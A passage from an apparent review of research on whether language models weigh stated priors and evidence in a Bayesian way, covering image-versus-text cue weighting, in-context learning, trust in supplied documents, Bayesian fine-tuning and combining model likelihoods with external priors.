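The researchers blurred the images and replaced words in the passages at random. They fitted the two weights to cases where at most one source was degraded, then predicted the answers to new questions where both were degraded. The equation explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rule that followed the more confident source explained 45% to 61%.

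These models therefore behave as if they had a prior and separate evidence from each source, and added them. When Barua and colleagues also let the weight of the prior vary, it was close to 1 in three models and between 0.53 and 0.66 in Qwen3.5. This is good evidence against a missing likelihood, at least for everyday visual questions. But the prior was each model's own preference, and the researchers did not vary it independently of the evidence. The models might give a different weight to a prior stated as a number in the prompt.

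The experiment also shows how easily strong evidence can be mistaken for heavily weighted evidence. The text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, probably because the passages stated their answers outright. Qwen3.5 gave text evidence only about 0.6 times the weight of image evidence, yet it favoured the text on questions about real-world scenes. An experimenter who only counted its choices might have concluded that it gave text too much weight.

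### Tracing the choice between an image and an expectation

A study from November 2026 looked inside the models at a similar conflict. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used pictures that contradict a common expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They kept the pictures for which a model preferred the expected answer when it saw no image, and used the strength of that preference as the prior. They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this equation to eleven open models with eight different designs:

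log odds that the image's answer wins = a × log clarity − b × prior strength + c

Ten of the eleven models gave the answer supported by the image more often when the picture was clearer and when the prior was weaker. For the eleventh, Gemma 3, the effect of the prior was too uncertain to establish. The effects of image clarity and prior strength were additive on the log-odds scale, with no detectable interaction.

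The estimates of b were only 0.09 to 0.24, but unlike the prior weights in the earlier regression, b can be low even if a model gives its prior full weight. The equation predicts which answer wins across many pictures, and differences in how strongly the pictures support their answers lower b. When Vankadaru and DuTell strengthened or weakened the prior for the same picture by adding words to the prompt, the effect was indeed larger. Clarity and prior strength together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes, so they poorly predict any single decision.

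To trace the evidence through the layers, the researchers ran each model on a picture and replaced some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a greyscale copy. They checked how much of the greyscale copy's effect on the answer this replacement reproduced. The evidence moved from the image's positions to the position where the answer forms, at a point between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers.

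Attention heads, which copy information between positions, then wrote the evidence into the answer. In seven of the eight designs, disabling 20 of these heads reversed 4% to 25% of the decisions that had followed the image. Amplifying them was less useful, recovering 12% to 33% of the decisions that had followed the prior.

The evidence took the same route when the picture agreed with the prior, so these models don't seem to need a special mechanism for overriding an image. The prior can win just by outweighing the evidence when the two are added. Improving the picture helps only if it was poor. Restoring the unexpected object in a heavily blurred picture made the image's answer win 10 to 35 percentage points more often, but sharpening the object in a clear picture did not help.

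GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also relied more on pictures when they were clearer, although the researchers could test only these models' outward behaviour. As in Barua and colleagues' experiment, the prior was the model's own expectation, so the study does not show how a stated base rate affects the answer.

### What fits into one forward pass

A model that must answer in one word has to find the base rate and the test's accuracy in the prompt, convert them to a common scale, combine them and turn the result into an answer in a single forward pass. Writing out the steps gives it many passes and lets it reuse intermediate results, which could explain why reasoning helps so much with numerical problems. When reasoning was turned on, Filbry and colleagues got nearly exact posteriors from models that had failed without it, so those models already had the necessary knowledge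 in their weights.

A model can in principle combine a prior with evidence in a single pass. ACE approximates a posterior this way, and Filbry and colleagues cite other transformers that can approximate Bayesian inference when trained to. The limit may therefore come from what ordinary language models have learned to do in one pass rather than from their architecture. Barua and colleagues' models also added their prior and evidence without writing any steps, but both were already preferences inside the network. A model given numbers such as 1%, 90% and 9% in a prompt has to do arithmetic first, which may be the harder part.

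Besides adding computation, reasoning may also lead a model to follow worked solutions from its training text, in which the base rate has its own step. An experimenter could separate the two effects by replacing the model's reasoning with an equal number of meaningless tokens. If these helped as much as real steps, extra computation would be the likely reason that reasoning helps. Jhang's results suggest that the content matters, because a template with labelled lines but no calculation made three of four models worse.

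### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

A broader theory holds that language models perform Bayesian inference whenever they learn from examples in a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every training document has a hidden concept, such as the usual format of a short biography, that determines how the text continues. A model has to infer this concept to predict the next word. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model infers that the text pairs names with nationalities and completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

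The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose 1% of documents pair names with nationalities and 99% pair them with occupations, and each example is 20 times as likely under the nationality concept as under the occupation concept. The posterior probability of the nationality concept is 17% after one example, 80% after two and 99% after three.

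A list of examples differs from ordinary documents, because a biography does not normally jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's top answer still converges to the best possible one if each example provides enough evidence about the concept to outweigh this difference. Their proof assumes that a simple kind of random process generates the documents and that the model has learned its distribution perfectly. When they trained small networks on such artificial text, the networks could learn from examples in a prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden concepts in the training text.

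Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, extend the Bayesian account to all text generation, treating the trained model as the prior and the prompt as the evidence. Their only experimental support is visualisations of word probabilities in a Llama model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a similar account to large models and to the effects of pushing a model's internal state in a chosen direction.

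The prior in Xie and colleagues' theory is over kinds of documents rather than diseases. A model could therefore use perfectly Bayesian inference to recognize correctly that a prompt resembles an online discussion, yet give the wrong answer about the patient because it reproduces the base-rate neglect common in such discussions.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the theory with the martingale property, which requires that a model's prediction stay the same on average when it is updated on data sampled from its own predictions. Suppose a coin has landed on heads 7 times in 10 flips. With a flat prior, the next flip has a 66.7% chance of heads. Another head would raise this to 69.2% and a tail would lower it to 61.5%, but the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 66.7%. If a model generates further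 flips itself and its average prediction drifts, its predictions have changed without any new information.

Falck and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 coin flips and had them generate more. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, more models drifted outside that range. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested deviated in at least some settings. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

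The long runs are weaker evidence than the short ones because small errors accumulate, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. If a model departs from Bayesian behaviour in 1% of its steps, the chance of at least one departure is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the same idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer a question many times in a row, with its earlier answers kept in its context. The average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Adding five answers from separate runs to the prompt removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it. A Bayesian predictor would have to be stable in this way, but stability alone does not prove that a model is Bayesian.

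Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that the models are not exactly Bayesian, and ask how much the deviations matter. The order of coin flips changes a model's predictions, although it should make no difference. Suppose the correct probability is 50%, and the model gives 40% for one order and 60% for the other. The average over both orders is the correct 50%, but using only one order adds an average of about 0.03 bits of surprise per prediction compared with using the correct probability.

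After 256 flips, the predictions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than Bayesian ones. Averaging the predictions over different orders of the flips reduced the gap to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. Chlon and colleagues trace the order effect to positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each token's position. Small transformers they trained without it made the same prediction for every order. They also found that altering the internal record of the counts in Qwen2.5 7B changed its prediction, so a model can keep and use such a record without writing out intermediate steps. Gupta and colleagues got less favourable results, with some models giving half of the weight to the latest flip, but they tested different models and used a coin whose bias changed.

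The two sides mostly answer different questions. Falck and colleagues test whether a model obeys the rules of Bayesian prediction, while Chlon and colleagues measure how much breaking those rules worsens predictions on average. A model can break the rules and still predict almost as well on average, but a user benefits from averaging only by running the prompt in several orders.

Neither experiment tested a stated prior. Chlon and colleagues' Bayesian reference starts with a prior that has as much weight as one observed flip, so it has almost no influence after 256 flips. After four flips, when the prior still had a fifth of the weight, the models' order-averaged predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies. This suggests that the models have a sensible prior of their own for coins, but they could still fail to use a sentence about the coin's bias.

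### When a stated number deserves doubt

Some underuse of a stated prior may be reasonable when the stated figure could be wrong. Suppose a model is told that 1% of patients have a disease, treats this figure as 80% likely to be right, and otherwise uses a base rate of 20%. Its effective prior is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%. After a test result with a likelihood ratio of 10, its posterior is 33.5%, compared with 9.2% if it fully accepted the stated figure.

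A positive test also lowers the probability the model assigns to the stated 1% base rate, from 80% to 61%. This is because, given the mammogram's accuracy, 9.8% of patients test positive if the base rate is 1%, and 25.2% do if it is 20%. The posterior is 9.2% with a 1% base rate and 71.4% with a 20% base rate, and weighting these by 61% and 39% gives 33.5% again. Using the original weights of 80% and 20% would give 21.6%, which is too low.

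Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, studied when language models accept supplied information over their own belief. They asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news, first without help and then with a document containing an answer. In many of the documents, they had replaced the correct answer with a wrong one. The table shows how often each model adopted the document's answer:

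| Model | Document wrong, model's own answer right | Document right, model's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

The models followed wrong documents less often when the documents' answers were further from their own. For example, GPT-4o's answer for the maximum daily dose of a drug was 20 mg, and the correct dose was 30 mg. It adopted the document's figure when this was 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the document gave 3 mg or 300 mg. Models also followed the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject, when the probability they gave their own answer was 10 percentage points higher.

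Rational doubt would produce both patterns, but the patterns don't show that the models doubted by the right amount. Wu and colleagues used far more wrong documents than a user would normally encounter, so a model that usually trusts documents could do badly on their test and well in normal use. They also measured a choice between two answers, whereas a model given a base rate can combine it with its own belief. The results, which are from 2024 models, support the idea that doubt could cause base-rate neglect but don't show that it does.

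GPT-4 also followed documents less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgement than when the prompt told it to adhere strictly to the document. It may therefore help to tell the model when a base rate is known to be exact.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction. They took the model's answers with and without the document, ranked its confidence in each against its usual confidence in that condition, and kept the answer with the higher rank. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of cases in which it wrongly rejected a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

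### Telling doubt from error

Experimenters can distinguish doubt from a constant underweighting of the prior by testing a wide range of stated base rates. The table uses the same model as before, which trusts any stated figure with 80% probability and otherwise believes 20%:

| Change in stated base rate | Change in effective prior | Measured prior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 4.1% to 4.8% | 0.07 |
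| 1% to 10% | 4.8% to 12% | 0.41 |
| 10% to 30% | 12% to 28% | 0.78 |

A model that always gave the log prior odds half their proper weight would score 0.5 in every row. The doubting model hardly responds to the stated prior at the lowest base rates, because its own estimate of the base rate keeps the effective prior above 4%. It also treats a stated 50% as 44%, while a model that only underweights the prior would leave 50% unchanged.

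This kind of doubt cannot explain overuse. Mixing a stated number with a fixed belief reduces the effect of changing that number, so the prior weight cannot exceed 1. Laubrock's weights of 1.3 to 3.9 must have another cause, unless the models relied on some of the stated shares more than others.

Another test is to change the source of the number. An experimenter could attribute the same 1% to a rumour, a national registry or a computer program that gives each simulated patient a 1% chance of disease. The program's figure is certain to be correct, so a model that still underuses it is making an error. The experimenter could also ask for the probability of disease before giving any test result. An answer of 4.8% would indicate that the model doubts the stated figure, while 1% followed by 33.5% after a positive test would indicate an error. However, a model may repeat the 1% from the prompt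 without accepting it.

A model's written working can reveal an error. *DIAG* (2026) describes a model solving a problem about two machines. Machine A makes 60% of the items and has a 5% defect rate, while machine B makes 40% and has a 3% defect rate. For the probability that a defective item came from A, the model calculated 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5%. It left out the production shares, which looks like an error rather than doubt. With the shares included, the answer is 5/7, or about 71%. The model then checked that its two probabilities summed to 1, but they would have done so with any defect rates.

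The two answers are only nine percentage points apart, so the mistake is easy to miss. In a follow-up problem, machine A makes 1% of the items. The correct answer is then 1.7%, but ignoring the shares still gives 62.5%. A model that assigned 80% probability to the stated share being correct and 20% to the machines having equal shares would answer 17%.

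## Training language models to weigh priors correctly

If a model misweights stated priors because its training never rewarded the correct weight, training on better-chosen problems might correct this. Researchers have recently fine-tuned language models on problems with computable posteriors, and the models became much better at learning from evidence. But none of this training stated a base rate in the prompt, as a number or in a sentence, and varied it from problem to problem, so it is still unknown whether such training teaches a model to use a new stated prior.

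### Learning from an ideal assistant's guesses

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, and recommends one. A simulated user then reveals which flight they wanted. The user never describes their preferences, so the model has to infer them from these choices.

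Each user has a preference for each of the four features, on a five-step scale from −1 (wants low values, such as a low price) to 1 (wants high values). The user multiplies each feature's value by the preference for it, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users, leaving out the one who doesn't care about any feature.

With so few possibilities, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by giving all 624 users the same probability. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It then recommends the flight that scores best under the average of the remaining preferences.

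A smaller version of the task shows how one update works. In this version, only price and duration matter, and a user can want low values, want high values or not care. Excluding the user who cares about neither leaves eight types, each with a prior of 1/8. The user picks a cheap, long flight (price 0.1 and duration 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1) over an expensive, short one (0.9 and 0.2). The three types that want a low price would make this choice, as would the type that ignores price but wants a long flight. Each of these four now has a probability of 1/4, so the chance that the user wants a low price has risen from 3/8 to 3/4. The same update can be calculated with odds, starting from prior odds of 3 to 5. All of the low-price types choose this flight but only one in five of the others does, so the likelihood ratio is 5 and the posterior odds are 3 to 1.

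If the next two flights cost the same, the Assistant recommends the longer one, because two of the four remaining types want a long flight and only one wants a short flight. This is a mistake for a user who wants cheap, short flights, but it is the best guess after a single choice.

In Bayesian teaching, the language model learns to reproduce the Assistant's recommendations, including such mistakes. Qiu and colleagues compared this with training on the flights that the users actually wanted. Both methods used 6,240 conversations, ten for each user. The table shows how often the models then picked the right flight after five rounds, where guessing would give 33%:

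| Model | Before training | Trained on true choices | Trained on the Assistant's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The Assistant itself reached 81%. Llama 3 70B, the best of the untrained models, reached 58%, and people who took the assistant's role for some of the users reached 47%.

Wrong guesses teach better than right answers partly because the Assistant's recommendation depends only on information the model also has. In the first round, nothing in the conversation indicates what the user wants, so the true choice is partly noise that the model cannot predict. With enough data, training on true answers should produce the same result, as it did for ACE, the network that takes a histogram as its prior. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added examples, so a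 shortage of data may not be the whole explanation. Mistakes alone do not help. When the researchers replaced 40% of the true choices with random wrong flights, roughly matching the Assistant's own error rate, Gemma reached only 45%.

The training also carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on real products in a simulated online shop. Training directly on the shopping task gave 84%, so the transfer was incomplete. It is still useful because shoppers vary too much for anyone to write down an exact Bayesian assistant for the shop.

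The trained Gemma did better than its teacher, the Assistant, when simulated users chose a flight they didn't want 10% to 60% of the time. The Assistant treats every choice as reflecting the user's real preferences, so it permanently rules those preferences out after one mistaken choice.

### Whether the trained model has beliefs

A model could copy the Assistant's answers without having anything like its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by looking inside the same models. It first compares their answers with the Assistant's. The version of Gemma trained on the Assistant's recommendations agreed with it 84% of the time, the version trained on true choices 69%, and the untrained version at close to the chance rate. When the version trained on recommendations disagreed with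 the Assistant, it usually favoured the Assistant's second choice over its third, giving them average probabilities of 52% and 17%.

The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity at one layer. The Assistant's belief about the user after four rounds is its prior for the fifth, and its belief after the fifth round is the posterior. As a stand-in for the likelihood, they used the change in belief that one round produced, and predicted it from the change in the network's activity over that round. All three quantities became readable between layers 15 and 25 of Gemma's 42 layers:

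| Quantity | Measure | Trained on the Assistant | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | Divergence (0 is a perfect match) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Posterior | Divergence (0 is a perfect match) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Change in belief | Correlation (1 is a perfect match) | 0.59 | 0.53 |

For the prior, a probe that always gave equal probabilities would have a divergence of 0.62 to 0.77, depending on the feature. The untrained model did no better.

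A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried to change the prior inside the network. To make the model believe that a user wants short flights, for example, they took the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant held this belief most strongly and averaged the model's internal activity over them. They then mixed this average equally with the model's own activity after the fourth round, across eight layers and 33 word positions. If the model's recommendations depend on this belief, they should change exactly when the Assistant's would change under the new belief.

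The score was the average of the success rates on these two kinds of case, so a model that never changed its answer would get 0.5. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the one trained on true choices 0.52. Random activity of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the first model's recommendations depend on the prior it has encoded, but there are several reasons to call the result partial:

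- Editing one layer at one position had no effect on the answers, so the belief must be spread over much of the network.
- The effect was weaker in Llama and close to chance in Qwen, although probes could read a prior in both.
- The researchers chose the layers and positions that worked best for the Bayesian-taught Gemma, which may have put the other version at a disadvantage.

The size of the effect also depends on how much activity the researchers replace. In a preliminary test, replacing a quarter of it produced 44% of the changes that should have occurred. Replacing all of it produced 96%, but also changed 24% of the recommendations that should have stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that the prior has an influence, but not whether its weight is correct.

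To see what limited the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues put the beliefs they had read with probes into the Assistant's formula for choosing a flight. This raised agreement from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-taught Gemma and from 69% to 78% for the other version. The Bayesian-taught Gemma was thus already making nearly full use of its readable beliefs, and most of its remaining errors came from the beliefs themselves. The same step raised agreement by about seven points for the Bayesian-taught Qwen, which used its encoded beliefs less fully.

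### Separating bad beliefs from bad decisions

Teaching a model accurate beliefs does not guarantee that it will use them. Qiu and colleagues also trained a version of Gemma only to report the preferences that the Assistant rated most probable. Recommendations calculated from its reports were right 79% of the time, but the model's own recommendations were right only 55%.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the two problems separately. They ask a model for a probability and for a decision, and tell it what each kind of mistake costs. The total regret is the expected cost of the model's decision minus the expected cost of the best one, both calculated with the correct posterior. It has two parts:

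- The belief loss is the regret the model would have if it made the best decision for the probability it reported.
- The optimization residual is the rest of the regret, which arises when the actual decision differs from the one its reported probability implies.

The woman with a positive mammogram has a 9.2% chance of cancer. If an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 2 and a missed cancer has a loss of 8, a biopsy is worthwhile when the probability of cancer is above 20%. Her expected loss is 1.82 with a biopsy and 0.73 without one, so choosing the biopsy gives a regret of about 1.08.

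| Reported probability | Decision | Belief loss | Optimization residual | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | Biopsy | 0 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 50% | Biopsy | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |
| 50% | No biopsy | 1.08 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 15% | No biopsy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The residual is negative in the third row because the decision is better than the reported belief. In the last row the probability is wrong but harmless, so belief loss doesn't always reveal a misweighted prior. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging over nine cost ratios, with decision thresholds from 10% to 90%. They also divide each regret by the largest possible regret, so the results below are percentages of that maximum.

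In their main test, a model sees a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and answers a question about a new case. With no features, the model only has to work out the base rate from the examples. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no regret with zero or one feature when they reasoned first. With five features, GPT-5.5's regret was 2.1% with reasoning, mostly from belief loss, and 3.4% without reasoning, more than half of it from optimization residual. Qwen 3.6 35B without reasoning had a regret of 9.3%, about two-thirds of it from optimization residual.

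The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities it had reported and asked only for decisions. It made the decision that the probability implied every time with reasoning and 88% of the time without it.

The reasoning models' belief loss probably does not come from failing to apply Bayes' rule. In the simulated data, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not include this information, so a model could reasonably use only past cases with exactly the same features. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers against the frequencies in those cases, GPT-5.5's regret with reasoning fell from 2.1% to about zero.

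### Rewarding beliefs, decisions or both

Sun and colleagues next trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. They trained it on the tables, on predicting hail from short weather descriptions, and on predicting a respiratory infection from clinical notes. A simulation supplied the correct posterior for each task.

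One reward depended on how close the reported probability was to the posterior, and another on the regret of the decision. A mixed version used each reward for half of the problems. In the sequential version, the model reported a probability and then made a decision in the same conversation, and it was rewarded for an accurate probability and for a decision that matched it.

The table shows by how many percentage points each reward raised or lowered regret. "Separate" means the model made its decision in a new conversation, and "together" means it made its decision just after reporting a probability.

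| Reward | Hail: belief loss | Hail: regret, separate | Hail: regret, together | Clinical: belief loss | Clinical: regret, separate | Clinical: regret, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | −12.5 | −2.4 | −11.1 | −7.9 | −2.5 | −3.7 |
| Decisions | −2.0 | −18.4 | −3.2 | −3.5 | −18.0 | −7.3 |
| Mixed | −13.6 | −15.9 | −12.3 | −6.9 | −15.3 | −8.9 |
| Sequential | −13.6 | −0.8 | −12.2 | −7.6 | −4.2 | −11.4 |

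Rewarding beliefs made the hail probabilities much more accurate, but it hardly improved the model's decisions when it didn't write down a probability first. Rewarding decisions taught the model to make good decisions directly, but most of the benefit disappeared when it had to report a probability first, perhaps because it then relied on a probability that was still poor.

The sequential reward worked well only in the format used for training. The mixed reward was always close to the best method in both formats, so it seems the safest choice when a developer cannot predict how users will ask. The differences on the tables followed a similar pattern but were smaller. The results also depend on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the sequential reward had almost no effect on clinical regret in either format.

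### Learning from probabilistic programs

Training on flights and hail gives a model practice with only a few kinds of problem. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) generated nearly 15,000 different problems in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A language model invents a scenario and a question about it. For example, Jamie's team wins most of its rounds in a diving contest, and the question is where Jamie ranks among 100 random athletes. The language model then writes a probabilistic program that specifies, in this example, how skill varies between athletes and how skill and chance produce the results. Running the program gives a posterior for the answer.

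The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on the whole posterior. If the program puts a 4% probability on rank 70, the model learns to give the number 70 a 4% probability. This worked better than training on the posterior's average alone. On new sports scenarios, Llama's answers explained 78% of the variation in people's answers, up from 51% and about the same as a set of earlier programs.

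On other tasks, the training improved Llama's calibration much more than its accuracy. On the MMLU knowledge questions, its calibration error fell from 28 to 11 percentage points, while its accuracy rose from 60.0% to 61.2%. On the flight task, its accuracy rose only from 37.8% to 39.3%. Its average penalty for giving the right flight a low probability fell from 2.91 to 1.25. Giving each of the three flights a probability of one third would have brought a lower penalty, 1.10, so the model had mostly learned to be less sure of its guesses.

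The answers treated as correct in this training come from programs, which can be wrong. In one example, a pickleball pair narrowly loses a match in strong wind after a tiring day. The program gives them a 0% chance of comfortably winning a rematch in calm weather the next morning, which looks more like a fault in the program than a sensible posterior. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers matched the programs' less closely than the untrained Llama's did, but they may have rested on different assumptions about details the scenarios left out.

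### What happened to the prior

The studies differ in how they handled the prior during training:

| Training problems | Did the prior vary? | Did the prompt contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | No, all users were equally likely | No |
| Hail and clinical notes | No, each task had one simulated population | No |
| Tables of past cases | Yes | Only through the labelled cases |
| Probabilistic programs | It could differ between programs | Not as a stated base rate |

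Training on a single population does not determine how much weight a model learns to give the prior, as the example of a clinic with a fixed 10% base rate showed. The flight, hail and clinical training can teach a model to update on evidence, but it does not test whether the model can use a new stated prior. The tables come closer to testing this, but a model can still look up how often similar cases had the outcome, so it never has to combine a separate base rate with new evidence.

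The flight training seems to have replaced one fixed prior with another. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Before training, Gemma was less accurate for users whose preferences were further from those it expected. This pattern disappeared after Bayesian teaching, as we would expect if the model had learned that all users are equally likely.

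Real travellers want some kinds of flight more often than others. When Qiu and colleagues tested the models on choices by 500 people, the untrained models did well from the start because people's preferences were fairly predictable, but these models learned nothing from later rounds. An airline that knows what its customers prefer would want to give the trained model a better prior. In the example with eight types, the chance that the user wants a low price was 75% after one choice. If the airline knows that 80% of its customers want low prices, and the types within each group remain equally likely, the prior odds are 4 to 1 and the posterior odds are 20 to 1, or 95%.

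Qiu and colleagues varied the teacher's prior between training runs. Gemma reached 76% when the prior gave all types of user equal probability, 71% when it matched a language model's prior about users, and 66% when it was the opposite of that prior. All types of user were equally common in the test, so students that had learned an uneven prior would be expected to do worse. But each student was trained with only one prior, and no prompt mentioned it.

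Their closest test of stated information was to write the Assistant's current beliefs about the user into the prompt. This raised the untrained Gemma's accuracy only from 37% to 38%. The same test on the trained version would have been more informative, but they did not report one. Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiment shows that the trained Gemma can act on a prior placed directly in its internal activity, but a sentence in the prompt may not produce that activity.

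The reward for beliefs may partly have taught the model how common hail is in the simulation. Sun and colleagues list a different prior as one possible cause of belief loss. Telling the untrained model the base rate would show how much of the 12.5-point improvement came just from learning that rate.

Sun and colleagues varied the cost of each mistake stated in the prompt. They trained models on tables with four of the nine cost ratios and tested them on the other five. With the mixed reward, regret fell by 2.7 points on the ratios used in training and 2.5 points on the new ones. Models might learn to use new base rates in the same way if the stated rate also varied and affected the reward, although the untrained model may already have been able to use costs.

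### A training set with a changing prior

The flight task would need only a small change. Each conversation would begin by stating what share of the airline's customers want low prices, and the program would draw the user from a population with that share. The Assistant would start from the same prior. In the example with eight types, the same first choice would then have different correct answers:

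| Stated share who want low prices | Correct probability after the choice | Answer of a model that always assumes equal types |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 75% |
| 37.5% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 95% | 75% |

Training on the same choices with several different stated shares would penalise a model that ignored the share or gave it too much weight. The shares should cover a wide range, including very small values. They should also be independent of the strength of the evidence, or the model could infer one from the other.

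The wording needs to vary too, because reversing the order of the two shares changed the prior weight in Laubrock's experiment. Some prompts should contain irrelevant percentages, such as the share of another airline's customers who want low prices, so that the model does not learn to react to every number in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues' method could supply much of this variety. Their programs already contain priors, so a script could change a prior, write the new value into the scenario and rerun the program to get the new posterior.

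The problems would be more useful if the model had to judge the strength of the evidence itself, such as a user's choices or a clinical note, and answer in a single step. Numerical problems with stated likelihoods would be a weak test because reasoning models already solve them. Comparing the trained model with two others would show what the stated prior contributed. One would be trained on the same problems with a constant base rate, and the other with the varying base rates removed from the prompts.

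The final test should use base rates, wordings and subjects that were absent from training, and measure the prior weight by changing only the stated base rate. Higher accuracy would not be enough to show that the training worked, because a model can also become more accurate by reading the evidence better. If the training worked, the prior weight would be close to 1 on the new problems, and the model would still give the evidence its proper weight.

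## Getting priors and likelihoods from the model and combining them outside it

A user can give a stated prior its correct weight without retraining the model. The user asks the model only how well the input fits each class, takes the prior from a person or a database, and applies Bayes' rule in ordinary code. The prior's weight is then exactly 1, regardless of how the model would have used the same prior in a prompt. The weak point is the likelihoods, which still come from the model.

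### A three-class example

Suppose a laptop repair shop sorts customers' messages by the likely fault. One customer writes that the laptop turns on and its fan spins, but the screen stays black. The shop's records supply the prior for three possible faults. For each fault, a program asks a language model in a separate conversation how many of 100 owners with that fault would describe these symptoms. The code then multiplies each answer by the prior and divides by the total:

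| | Broken screen | Loose memory | Faulty graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, from the shop's records | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Likelihood, from the model | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Posterior (product ÷ 0.24) | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so the posterior would stay the same if the model halved all three. But if it answered 30% for the broken screen when the correct figure was 10%, the posteriors would be 50%, 33% and 17%, and the shop would replace the screen first. A threefold error in the prior would have the same effect. Tripling a likelihood changes the posterior less when the posterior is already near 0% or 100%, raising 1% only to 2.9% and 90% only to 96%.

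The method also fails if the model's estimate already reflects the prior. If a program asks the model how likely each fault is given the message, the output includes the model's own prior for the faults. If that prior matches the shop's records, the model outputs 25%, 50% and 25%, and multiplying by the prior again gives 46%, 46% and 8%. The model's output for a nearly uninformative message, such as "My laptop doesn't work", would show any such prior or label preference, and the code could divide it out as with an empty input.

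### When the model also supplies the prior

A user without records might ask the model for the prior too. In an early example, *LMPriors* (2022), Choi, Cundy and colleagues gave GPT-3 the names and descriptions of variables and asked whether each was likely to help predict an outcome. This prior covered which variables matter, so the paper shows that a model's general knowledge can guide a statistical method, but not that the model can accurately estimate how common a class is.

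To interpret a diagnostic test, doctors need a prior of the second kind, the pre-test probability of a disease. This is the probability that the patient has the disease given what the doctor knows before the test. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried to get this probability from Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat. They used the records of 660 patients at a large American medical centre, converting each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text. Doctors had reviewed the charts to establish who had sepsis, arrhythmia or heart failure.

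One method asked a yes-or-no question and compared the probabilities of the two answer tokens. Another asked the model to state a percentage. As a baseline, the researchers trained XGBoost, a conventional classifier, on the original numbers. The table shows the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, in percentage points:

| | Sepsis | Arrhythmia | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
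| Share of patients with the condition | 43% | 16% | 11% |
| Answer tokens, Mistral | 7 | 18 | 21 |
| Answer tokens, Llama | 7 | 21 | 25 |
| Stated percentage, Mistral | 27 | 43 | 59 |
| Stated percentage, Llama | 28 | 25 | 77 |
| XGBoost | 9 | 2 | 10 |

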